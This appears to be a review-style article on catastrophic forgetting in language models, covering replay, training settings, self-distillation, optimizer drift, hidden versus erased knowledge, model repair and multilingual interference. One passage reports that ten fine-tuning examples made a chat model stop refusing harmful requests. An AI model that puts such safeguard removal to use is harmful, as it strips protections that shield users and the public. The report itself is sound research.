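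To find out when replay fails, Marek and colleagues compared two versions of a model with 6 million parameters, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter (about 120 million tokens) and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with penalties of different strengths. The version with less pretraining got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other could improve its Spanish only if its English got worse, and the strength of the penalty determined how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost.

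Marek and colleagues trained small models on mixtures of English and Spanish, with varying shares of Spanish, until the models stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages, which points to lack of room. In 1989, by contrast, mixed training had succeeded, which ruled out lack of room in that case.

Two more comparisons support this. Among models with 6 million parameters, those with longer pretraining forgot more English when they learned Spanish. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same loss in pretraining, the larger ones forgot less. Every model reached a set target in Spanish under a weak penalty but forgot a lot of English, while under a strong penalty the small models and those with long pretraining failed to reach the target even after 100 passes through the Spanish text.

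These experiments are the best evidence that skills can displace one another in a language model, but Marek and colleagues inferred how full the models were from their size and training rather than measuring the bits they stored. Long pretraining may also make a model easier to damage for reasons other than lack of room. A model can also be full because it stores information inefficiently, for example by keeping the same facts in two formats. Lack of room is still the most likely explanation because mixed training failed, at least with current training methods.

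Most of the models in the study had 46 million parameters or fewer. In a larger test, a model with 205 million parameters first learned from 30 billion tokens of educational web text, about 150 per parameter, and then from 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at predicting the educational text. Replay prevented most of this damage, and replaying text the model had generated worked about as well as replaying real pretraining data. With LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

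The largest test used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which learned the hardware language Verilog from about 200,000 examples. Llama's developers have not released its pretraining data, so Marek and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote text much like a web page, a paper or a program. With the KL penalty on this text, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the scores on the same tests, though three tests could easily miss losses elsewhere.

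The form of the penalty also mattered. The KL penalty worked equally well with another model family's pretraining data instead of the model's own text. But when Marek and colleagues trained the Llama model to predict this substitute text in the usual way, it forgot more than it did with no replay at all. They suggest that this gave the model a second new kind of text to learn, whereas the KL penalty only discourages changes in its predictions.

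### Choosing settings for both gain and retention

A developer can avoid much forgetting without replay by choosing a suitable learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). Developers usually choose both by looking only at the new task. To measure how this affects older abilities, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to choose the right software tool for a request and fill in its inputs. They also tested six older abilities, including programming, following instructions and general knowledge.

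| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use (%) | Average of six older abilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| Lower learning rate, batches of 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |

A developer who looked only at tool use would choose the higher learning rate. The model trained at that rate scores 1.03 points higher on tool use but retains 9.27 points less of its old abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the gain is one more correct answer on average.

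The contrast was even greater for Llama-3.1-8B trained on general-knowledge questions. With a high learning rate and large batches, the model gained 9.3 points on these questions and lost 33.0 points on a set of other abilities. With a lower rate and smaller batches, it gained 12.1 points and did slightly better on the other abilities than before. If the model had forgotten old skills to make room for the new one, we would expect the run that learned more to have forgotten more.

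Low learning rates have drawbacks. Marek and colleagues found that halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model needs to reach the same result, and that below some point, lowering it further does not reduce forgetting. Replay let their models learn quickly at a high rate without the usual forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that a third pass through the data at a low rate did not fully match the gains from two passes at a higher rate.

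Carefully chosen training settings did not prevent all forgetting. When the 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions from the American bar exam, the best compromise between learning and forgetting was a gain of 23.3 points on those questions and a loss of 9.9 points on nine older abilities. Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model. It also forgot a great deal under some settings and little under others that gave similar gains, so they concluded that limited capacity alone doesn't explain catastrophic forgetting. The larger model did forget less after learning the bar exam questions, losing 5.3 points, but it also gained less, at 19.9 points.

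Scores fell most on tasks in which the model has to write an answer, such as a program or a solution to a math problem. At the highest learning rate, they fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. So the models may have kept more knowledge than their written answers suggest.

### Whether a model has to learn from its own outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, attribute forgetting to training on answers the model did not write, as in ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely, which they say lets it keep its old skills.

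They also devised a method, called self-distillation, to get this benefit from a fixed set of example answers. The model in training writes its own answer to a question. A second copy of the model, which is also given the correct answer, predicts each next token of the first copy's answer. Training then moves the first copy's predictions towards the second copy's. The second copy's parameters slowly follow those of the first, so it improves as well.

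Joshi and colleagues compared self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning. They chose the settings for each method based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in nine older abilities.

| New task | Method | Gain (points) | Loss on older abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.5 | 2.8 |
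| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were about equally good on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on the exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates, but it also caused severe forgetting when the rate was high enough. A model can therefore keep its old skills without learning from its own outputs, but learning from them makes this easier, especially on a task that would otherwise cause a lot of forgetting.

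Preference optimisation gives another reason to doubt that a model's own outputs are essential. It trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and those answers can come from an existing collection rather than from the model itself. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested a wide range of abilities before and after further training on legal or medical material. Under matched training conditions, scores fell by an average of 2.7 percent after preference optimisation and 12.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Preference optimisation may have changed the models less, so the comparison does not show that it is a better way to learn the same material.

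Reinforcement learning can add a substantial skill with no visible loss. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to control robot arms. Its success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 1.6 to 74.4 percent. After further robot training, its scores on nine tests of reasoning, programming and vision had changed by an average of −0.15 points, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the claim of Shenfeld and colleagues but isn't a test of it, because Tang and colleagues did not train a comparison model by ordinary fine-tuning. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that every new skill displaces an old one, although nine tests can't rule out small losses elsewhere.

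### How training damages words it never uses

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces one way that training overwrites old skills. The damage occurs in the head, the model's last matrix, which scores how likely each token is to come next. If a model that knows English is then trained only on Korean text, most English tokens are never the correct next token, so training lowers their scores slightly at every position.

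Each of these pushes is tiny, but Adam, the usual method for turning them into changes in the parameters, makes them much larger. Leaving out a small term that shrinks the parameters, Adam changes a parameter at each step by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the recent pushes, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant, usually 10^−8. If every push is 10^−7 in the same direction, then m and √v are both 10^−7, and the fraction is about 0.9. The parameter moves almost as far as the learning rate allows, however weak the pushes are. Pushes in varying directions would largely cancel out in m.

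To test whether this drift causes forgetting, Han and colleagues froze the parts of the head that received the weakest pushes while the models learned Korean. In five models, this removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting without reducing how much Korean they learned. Freezing the same number of parameters in the layers before the head removed at most 12 percent.

They then found a simpler remedy, raising ε to 10^−4 for the head alone. In the example above, the fraction falls from about 0.9 to about 0.001, so the drift almost stops, while parameters that receive strong pushes can still move. The change removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models still learned Korean about as well as before, except in some runs of the smallest one. The remedy adds no parameters and leaves learning intact, so lack of room can't have caused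 the forgetting it prevents.

This change works best when the new text leaves out much of the old vocabulary. When the models learned from instructions written in English, it removed only 6 to 15 percent of the forgetting. In that case, most of the damage was in the earlier layers, which hold new and old knowledge together. In one of two models tested, slowing the updates to those layers also slowed learning.

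The finding may explain why less selective ways of limiting changes to a model involve a trade-off. Thede and colleagues separately tried LoRA and blending a fine-tuned model's parameters with the original ones. Both methods reduced forgetting only by giving up some of the gain on legal tasks, and the researchers conclude that learning and retention are in conflict. But both methods limit useful changes as well as harmful ones. When Han and colleagues limited mainly the harmful changes, most of their models retained more of what they had already learned without learning less of the new material.

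### Whether larger models forget less

If models forget because they are full, larger models should forget less, other things being equal. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues reported that large pretrained networks, most of them image classifiers, forgot less than small ones, and that more pretraining data also reduced forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that larger language models forget less too, but that more pretraining makes a small one forget more. The effect of extra pretraining may therefore depend on how much room a model has left.

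Thede and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect on forgetting among seven models with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters. Smaller models lost more of some abilities, such as citing the right source, but model family often mattered more than size. After legal training, a model with 80 billion parameters scored slightly higher on a test of general knowledge but 16.4 percent lower on tasks in other languages. They trained all seven models with the same settings, which may have suited some models better than others. Because the learning rate matters so much, this could hide a real effect of size or produce a false one.

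Han and colleagues compared five models from the Pythia family, which share a design but differ in size. They trained each model on 40 million tokens of Korean. The table shows how much each model's loss rose on the kinds of text it had learned earlier.

| Parameters | Korean tokens per parameter | Rise in loss on old text (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 410 million | 0.099 | 0.96 |
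| 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.68 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0058 | 0.16 |
| 12 billion | 0.0034 | 0.15 |

The largest model forgot about a fourteenth as much as the smallest. Han and colleagues attribute this to how little new text the large models received for their size. Tokens per parameter here refers to the new training, whereas the figures of 20 and 17,000 in the study by Marek and colleagues refer to pretraining. Forgetting kept growing in longer runs: between 40 million and 160 million tokens, the increase in loss grew from 0.34 to 0.44 bits in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.06 to 0.11 bits in the 12-billion-parameter model.

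These longer runs show that large models forget more with more training, but they don't rule out that size protects against forgetting. Even after 160 million tokens, the largest model had forgotten far less than the small ones had after 40 million. It would have needed about 1.2 billion tokens to receive as much Korean per parameter as the 410-million-parameter model. Han and colleagues acknowledge that size and exposure vary together in the table. Pretraining per parameter also varies, because Pythia models of every size were trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, so the small models probably had less spare room at the start.

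Larger models seem to forget less in some controlled comparisons, but a large model can still forget a great deal if the training method is poor. A comparison would settle the matter if it gave models of different sizes the same amount of old and new text per parameter and used the best settings for each.

### When a network stops learning

A network can also get worse at learning new things, a failure called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta described it in 2024. According to Scienceline's *AI can't learn forever* (2025), one of their networks learned to recognise new kinds of objects one after another, and its accuracy fell from about 85 percent on the first ones to about 60 percent by the 5,000th. The network was tested on what it had just learned, so the decline is not forgetting.

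Loss of plasticity can look like lack of room, since both make new material hard to learn. But when nothing requires a model to keep its old skills, a full model can still learn by overwriting them, while one that has lost plasticity still learns poorly. In the experiments by Marek and colleagues, even the fullest models reached the target in Spanish when the penalty for forgetting English was weak.

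Dohare and colleagues propose periodically resetting the artificial neurons that contribute least to their starting values. This adds no parameters, so the network does not have to grow to keep learning. But it also erases whatever those neurons stored, so its success alone would not rule out that the network had been full. Dohare told Scienceline that the causes are still uncertain, and Clare Lyle of Google DeepMind said it was unclear whether the method would work in larger models. Most language-model experiments on forgetting add only one new task, too few for this kind of gradual decline to appear.

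## Whether forgotten knowledge is erased or only hidden

After fine-tuning, a model often fails to recall facts that its parameters still store. When recall drops suddenly early in fine-tuning, most of the lost facts are hidden like this. A slower loss, which affects each fact separately, continues alongside the sudden drop. Hidden facts still take up storage, so only the slower loss could mean that the model has reached its capacity.

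### Why a wrong answer does not prove a loss

A recall test usually measures only whether a model's top-ranked answer is right. Suppose a model is asked for someone's hometown and scores Boston 9, Lyon 7 and Denver 4, so it correctly answers Boston. If later training raises the score of every French city by 3, Lyon's score becomes 10 and the model answers Lyon. That answer is wrong, but the model still ranks Boston above Denver, so it has kept much of its information about this person.

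Researchers test whether information has survived by trying to recover it with a method that could not have supplied it. One such method is changing the prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Suhas Kotha and colleagues restored lost abilities this way in 2024.

Another method is brief retraining. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the old people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. They then retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the old people and tested them on the other half. Because the facts were random, this retraining could not have supplied the answers. Accuracy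 on the other half was still nearly 100 percent for copies taken during those 150 steps, and 96 percent for copies taken at the end of the new training. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of recoverable loss spurious forgetting.

The researchers also trained a chat model on ten examples that made it stop refusing harmful requests, then raised its refusal rate from 0 back to about 99 percent with ten examples of refusals. This is weaker evidence that forgotten knowledge is only hidden, because ten examples might be enough to teach a habit as simple as refusing.

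Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) note in *Heads collapse, features stay* that when a network no longer classifies old categories correctly, a simple linear classifier can often still separate them using the network's internal states. They found that replaying very few old examples protects these states, while keeping the network's answers correct usually takes many more.

### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

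Palit and colleagues found that training on new facts alone can first hide old facts and then reveal them again. They invented two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, with six attributes each, such as birthplace and employer. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers in half, one half for each group, so nobody in A shared a birthplace with anybody in B. They trained a transformer on both groups together until it recalled every fact. They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half, without replaying any old facts.

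Recall of group A fell to 53 percent by step 30. It rose to 93 percent as the model learned about the new people, then slowly declined to 75 percent. Palit and colleagues call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion. The model received no more training on group A, so the facts it recovered must have remained in its parameters.

In a version of the transformer without MLP layers, recall of group A collapsed further, to 12 percent. But for 86 percent of the facts about group A, this version still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half, much as the model in the example still ranked Boston above Denver. Recall of group B hardly changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly without collapsing.

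### How a common shift hides the facts

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network. It represents each question as a list of numbers with two parts, one that all questions share and one specific to the question. Real questions also share parts, since two questions about hometowns may differ only in the name. The network turns the list into a hidden state, rescales this state to a fixed length, and uses the result to score the possible answers. The rescaling is called normalization, and transformers do it too.

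Let α be the overlap between two questions that comes from the shared part. As training corrects the new facts, each old hidden state h moves at a rate of approximately

dh/dt = −α × (average error of the new facts),

where the error is the direction in which a new fact's state would have to move to raise its loss. All the new answers lie in B's half, so the errors agree that scores in that half should rise. The old states therefore all move in the same direction, and answers from B's half overtake the correct answers for group A. The old states barely move relative to one another, so what distinguishes one fact from another survives.

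If s is the size of this common shift, it changes at a rate of

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σc − su) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2),

where d is the number of dimensions and σ is the length of the part of each new state that is specific to its fact. The number c measures how much the common direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and u measures the same for the specific parts. Everything outside the inner brackets is positive, so the shift grows when σc − su is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

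Suppose σ is 1 and s is 2. Early in training, the common direction helps and the specific parts point to wrong answers, so c might be 0.5 and u might be −1. The bracket is then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts, c is close to 0 and u might be 1. The bracket is then about −2, and the shift shrinks.

This happens because normalization gives every state a fixed length, so a larger common part leaves a smaller specific part. Shrinking the specific parts lowers the loss while they are wrong and raises it once they are right. Training then removes the shift from both old and new states. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from the small network, it never recovered the old facts.

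Erosion instead happens because the specific parts of different questions also overlap slightly by chance, like the feature directions that cause crosstalk. Through these overlaps, learning each new fact pushes each old one in a slightly different direction, and nothing in the training pushes it back. When the small network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the most similar new question twice as often as the answer to a random new one.

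### Removing the shift

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should bring the old facts back. Palit and colleagues tested this in the small network by subtracting the part of the weight change that acts on what all questions share. When recall of group A was at its lowest, this raised it from 17 to 100 percent. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55 to only 91 percent, because erosion had begun. In the transformer with MLP layers, subtracting the average change in answer scores across group A raised recall at its lowest point from 53 to 99 percent.

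Preventing the shift throughout training did not help in the long run. The collapse never occurred, but the small network continued to gradually lose what it had learned. After 5,000 steps, it recalled 45 percent of group A, compared with 51 percent after ordinary training.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, on 422 real facts. It recalled 87 percent of them before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it in one run on invented people with random employers, cities, countries and languages, and in another on real products and their manufacturers. The change that training makes to a weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and they removed the strongest pattern from the change in each matrix.

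| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled (%) | Old facts after the edit (%) | New facts recalled (%) | New facts after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random pattern of the same size did not affect recall of the old facts. The edit also removed some of the new knowledge, but it does not seem to have simply returned the model to an earlier stage of training. The edited model recalled 79 percent of the old facts, compared with 72 percent for the model when ordinary training on the products had reached 66 percent recall of the new facts.

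When the new facts were about invented people, some of the old facts came back during training, but when they were about real products, recall of old facts kept falling. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker, so the common direction stays useful and training never removes the shift. The edit restored most of the facts lost in the product run, so even a steady decline in recall can be mostly due to facts being hidden rather than erased. However, they tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differed in other ways too.

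### Repairing damaged models

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) describes a way to restore abilities without retraining, by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with the original ones. The method keeps the strong patterns in the change, which Abro and Tahir take to carry the new skill, and discards the weak ones as noise. This is nearly the opposite of removing the strongest pattern. Both methods may work because the strongest pattern carried less and less of the shift as training continued in the experiments by Palit and colleagues, and Abro and Tahir repaired models after fine-tuning was complete.

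Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks each and tested nine other abilities. In 30 of the 126 comparisons, fine-tuning lowered the score by at least 3 percentage points. The repair recovered 80.9 percent of these losses on average, and the models kept 97.3 percent of their accuracy on the new tasks. Simply averaging the original and fine-tuned weights did almost as well, recovering 76.3 percent of the losses and keeping 97.5 percent of the accuracy on the new tasks, but it kept less of the improvement that fine-tuning had brought on other tests.

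In the worst case, fine-tuning the larger model to answer medical questions cut its school mathematics score from 93.0 to 1.1 percent. The repair raised the score to 81.6 percent, and averaging to 85.9 percent. Both kept the medical score at about 75 percent, up from 63 percent before fine-tuning.

Both methods use the original weights, so they may restore information that the fine-tuned model had lost. But the averaged model has no more parameters than the original and is good at both mathematics and medicine, so lack of capacity cannot explain most of the fall in mathematics performance. Abro and Tahir trained each model only once per task, so the exact figures could change with another run.

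*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the damaged model unchanged and adds a small network that corrects its internal states. A separate network, trained on repairs of other models, generates this addition without further training on the damaged model. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the repaired versions reached 93.4 percent of the original models' average score on general tests and kept 99.5 percent of the fine-tuned models' score on new tasks.

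But Tang and colleagues used general examples with correct answers to develop the repairs, so the added network may have added new knowledge instead of uncovering what the models had retained. On some tests, the repaired models scored well above the originals. Programming ability was harder to restore. After one model learned to classify legal text, its score on a programming test fell from 36.6 percent to 0, and the repair raised it only to 14.6 percent.

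### What hidden and eroded facts imply about room

If a model has learned new facts and the old ones are still recoverable, it has room for both. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the model had been trained on 20,000 new people by near the end of training and still held about 96 percent of the old facts. A sudden collapse of this kind is therefore not evidence that the model ran out of room and lost old knowledge to make space for new.

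Erosion could be such evidence, because information may actually be leaving the model. But old facts can also erode in a model that is nearly empty. Palit and colleagues' version without MLP layers had about 8.4 million parameters in its attention layers. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it would have room for about 17 million bits. The attributes of all 4,500 people come to about 0.2 million bits, so even with an allowance for their names, the facts would fill only a few percent of that room.

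To attribute forgetting to limited capacity, researchers would need to show that it gets worse as a model nears its capacity, or that training on mixed data also fails, as it did in the small models that Marek and colleagues trained on English and Spanish.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish recoverable from permanent damage by what happens to a feature's direction. If the direction turns while later layers keep measuring along the old one, adjusting those layers can restore the feature. If it turns towards another feature's direction, the two become harder to tell apart, and later layers cannot undo this. They measure how distinctly a network represents a feature. For two equally strong features with overlap r and no others, the measure is

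1 / (1 + r²),

which is 1 for perpendicular directions and 0.5 for identical ones. A shortage of dimensions can cause such overlap, but so can the training method. In the toy model that Masip and colleagues analyse, a feature may lose its distinct direction when the new task activates it but has no use for it, because nothing in the training then keeps it distinct.

### How far this applies to skills

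Whether a model has kept a fact is easier to test than whether it has kept a skill. Training on facts about one invented person cannot teach the model another's birthday, but every worked addition problem teaches it something about addition. A skill that returns after retraining may therefore have been learned again, so its return is good evidence of survival only if the model recovers it much faster than it could have learned it from scratch.

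Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found in small artificial tasks that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. It mostly added a thin "wrapper" that altered how the model used them, and a few steps of relevant training brought the abilities back into use.

A skill may also seem weaker because the model expresses it differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the commonsense score fell by 3 percentage points in all 12 fine-tuned versions of models that had learned to reason in Greek. The study attributes the fall to a change in how the models expressed their commonsense ability in long answers.

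The most detailed evidence on a skill comes from competition mathematics. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. One copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both solved about 95 percent of the test problems. After one pass of training on a set of everyday instructions, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0 percent, while the other stayed at 94.8 percent. Limited capacity is an unlikely cause, because the copy that lost accuracy had trained on far fewer different solutions.

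In Sheikh's tests, five steps of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Preventing the model from ending its answer, or prompting it to continue with the word "Wait", restored less than half. But the original model could already solve these problems, and training changed only a LoRA adapter. The parameters that held the skill were frozen, so they could not have lost it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes those parameters too and could do more lasting damage.

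## Whether skills learned together compete or help one another

Languages learned together in one model compete slightly but help one another, so a model needs only modestly more parameters to learn several times as many languages. Text and images can share a model with little loss if the model gets extra training. Performance on sound is much worse when most of the training data are text and images.

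These results come from joint training, in which a model learns several skills at the same time. Joint training tests competition more cleanly than sequential training does, because the loss covers every skill throughout and later training can't simply overwrite an earlier skill.

### Competition for parameters, data and training steps

Suppose one model trains on 40 billion tokens of French, and another of the same size trains on 20 billion tokens of French and 20 billion of Thai. If the bilingual model is worse at French, that may be only because it trained on half as much French, for half as many steps. A fairer comparison would train it on 40 billion tokens of each language. If its French is still worse, the cause is probably that the two languages share the same parameters. Repeating the comparison with larger models would show whether more parameters help.

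A further test can show whether the bilingual model lacked French data or training steps. If it reads its 20 billion French tokens twice, it gets the missing steps but no new text. It lacked steps if this brings its French up to the level of the monolingual model, and data if only new text does.

If a larger model removes the difference, that does not necessarily mean the smaller one had run out of storage. Two tasks can push the same parameters in conflicting directions even when a model has storage to spare, and a larger network has more ways to keep the tasks separate, just as a wider one has less overlap between its features. The best evidence for a shortage of storage is still the failure of mixed English and Spanish training in the study by Marek and colleagues.

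### What four times as many languages cost

Researchers use the phrase "curse of multilinguality" for the tendency of a model of fixed size to get worse at each language as it learns more of them. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied how languages interact in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For the curse itself, they trained models of 11 sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each, and fitted the formula

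L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

where L is the loss on one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens in that one language. L∞ is the irreducible loss. With a single language, K is 1 and the formula becomes the usual scaling law.

The exponent φ describes how adding languages affects the loss from limited model size, and ψ describes how it affects the loss from limited data. The estimates were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so going from one language to four, with the same model size and the same amount of text per language, raises the first loss by about 16 percent and lowers the second by about 5 percent. The added languages compete for the model's parameters, but their text also replaces some of the text the model would otherwise need.

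To keep the loss from rising when the number of languages grows by a factor of r, a developer can multiply the parameters by r^(φ/α) and the tokens per language by r^(ψ/β). For four times as many languages, that means 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data, so each language gets about 32 percent less data than before.

Longpre and colleagues did not test unrelated skills, but we can infer a comparison from description lengths. If skills share nothing, four times as many take four times as many bits to describe, so a full model would need four times the parameters. The figure of 1.4 suggests that a model can reuse most of what it has learned when it learns more languages. The comparison is rough because the formula holds the loss constant and doesn't count stored bits.

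Training the larger multilingual model instead of four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, saves almost two thirds of the parameters and about a third of the text, but only about 4 percent of the computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to the parameters times the tokens, so the larger model takes 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8 times as much as the original, while the four separate models would take four times as much.

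A model needs more parameters for each language added, but the number grows slowly. By the same formula, a model of 50 languages needs about 2.6 times as many parameters as a model of one. Fits to eight individual languages gave similar exponents, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual language.

### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also compared bilingual models with monolingual ones, all with 2 billion parameters. The monolingual models were trained on 42 billion tokens. A bilingual model that splits its training equally between two languages needs 84 billion tokens to get the same 42 billion in the language being compared. If it matches the monolingual model's loss at 84 billion tokens, the language pair scores 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

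Most language pairs had negative scores. The average was −0.23 for languages with the same script, which corresponds to about 94 billion tokens, and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. Some closely related languages helped each other, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian. Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a tenth of the 1,444 scores directly. They estimated the rest from how a multilingual model's performance changed when they trained it further on a single language.

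The negative scores are consistent with the negative ψ, which means that languages reduce one another's need for text. Each score gives the net effect in a model of one size, so it also includes the harm from sharing parameters. The scores were better in larger models, as expected if this harm shrinks with size. They were worse after longer training, which could mean that a second language helps most while the model still has a lot to learn. Running out of storage is an unlikely cause, because these models had read only about 40 tokens per parameter.

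Another comparison suggests the same thing. A model already trained on many languages learned a single one faster than a model trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and then did better. Longpre and colleagues don't explain why, but the result fits the idea that transfer matters most when a model has been trained on little text in a language.

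Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much the second helped the first, although the two amounts usually matched for close relatives such as French and Spanish. In theory, if knowing one language shortens the description of another, the saving is the same in both directions. The measured scores must therefore reflect more than shared information, perhaps including how hard each language is for the model to learn.

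Interference was almost universal in much smaller models. In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to fill in missing words, using every possible pair of 83 languages (about 3,400). Adding a second language made the model worse at the first in every case but one. The exception was that Bosnian improved slightly when the model also learned Croatian. Languages with the same script interfered less, but belonging to the same family made no clear difference. The effects were again lopsided. For example, adding Welsh did little harm to a model's performance in other languages, but adding other languages made it much worse at Welsh.

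The number of training steps may confound this apparently strong evidence that small models lack capacity. Every model trained for 10,000 steps, whether it learned one language or two, so the bilingual models probably had only about half as many steps for each language. That alone could make most of the scores negative.

Comparisons between partner languages avoid this problem. Alastruey and colleagues also trained 24-layer models and tested how well they recognised what a user wanted. A model trained only on Greek was right 45.8 percent of the time. Models trained on Greek and a second language averaged 42.7 percent when that language had interfered little with Greek in the small models, and 40.2 percent when it had interfered a lot. All these models trained for the same number of steps, so the 2.5-point gap must come from the choice of second language or the quality of its data.

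### How little room translations need in principle

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, ask how many dimensions a model needs to represent the same meanings in many languages. Their ideal representation meets three conditions. First, meanings have the same pattern of similarities in every language, so if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, the same holds in German. Second, every word is closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning. Third, no two words are so close that the model can't tell them apart.

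They prove that the number of dimensions this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The proof represents each word with a list of numbers for its meaning and a shorter list for its language. The English word "dog" becomes (dog, English) and the German "Hund" becomes (dog, German). A new language needs only one new short list, shared by all its words. The number of sufficiently distinct short lists grows exponentially with their length, much as the number of nearly perpendicular feature directions grows with a network's width. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world.

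This result, like those on superposition, concerns dimensions, not storage in bits. The model still has to learn that "Hund" means dog. Most such pairings are nearly as arbitrary as an invented person's birthday, so the storage needed for vocabulary should grow roughly in proportion to the number of unrelated languages. The proof also assumes that all languages express the same concepts, but Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that real languages don't and may need additional dimensions.

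The proof also does not guarantee that training will find such an efficient arrangement, and the small models that stored the same facts separately in two formats suggest that it may not. Bafna and colleagues therefore trained four-layer networks on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. The set-ups differed in whether the total training text grew with the number of languages, whether every language got an equal share, and which languages were tested.

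The curse appeared in four of the eight set-ups. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept a large amount of training text. In one of these, ten languages with plenty of text kept all of it as other languages were added, and the model represented those ten about as well as before. This suggests that much of the apparent competition between languages in these small models was probably due to having less text for each. Bafna and colleagues kept network size fixed, so they did not test whether more parameters would also have removed the competition.

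### The competition barrier

Text, images and sound are examples of modalities, or kinds of data. They have less in common on the surface than two languages do, so we might expect them to compete more. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, examined this in more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including speech, computer code and descriptions of molecules. For a model that learns two of them in equal amounts, they proposed the formula

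joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the total number of tokens. C is the most that the two can gain from having information in common. The last two terms are the cost of competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow.

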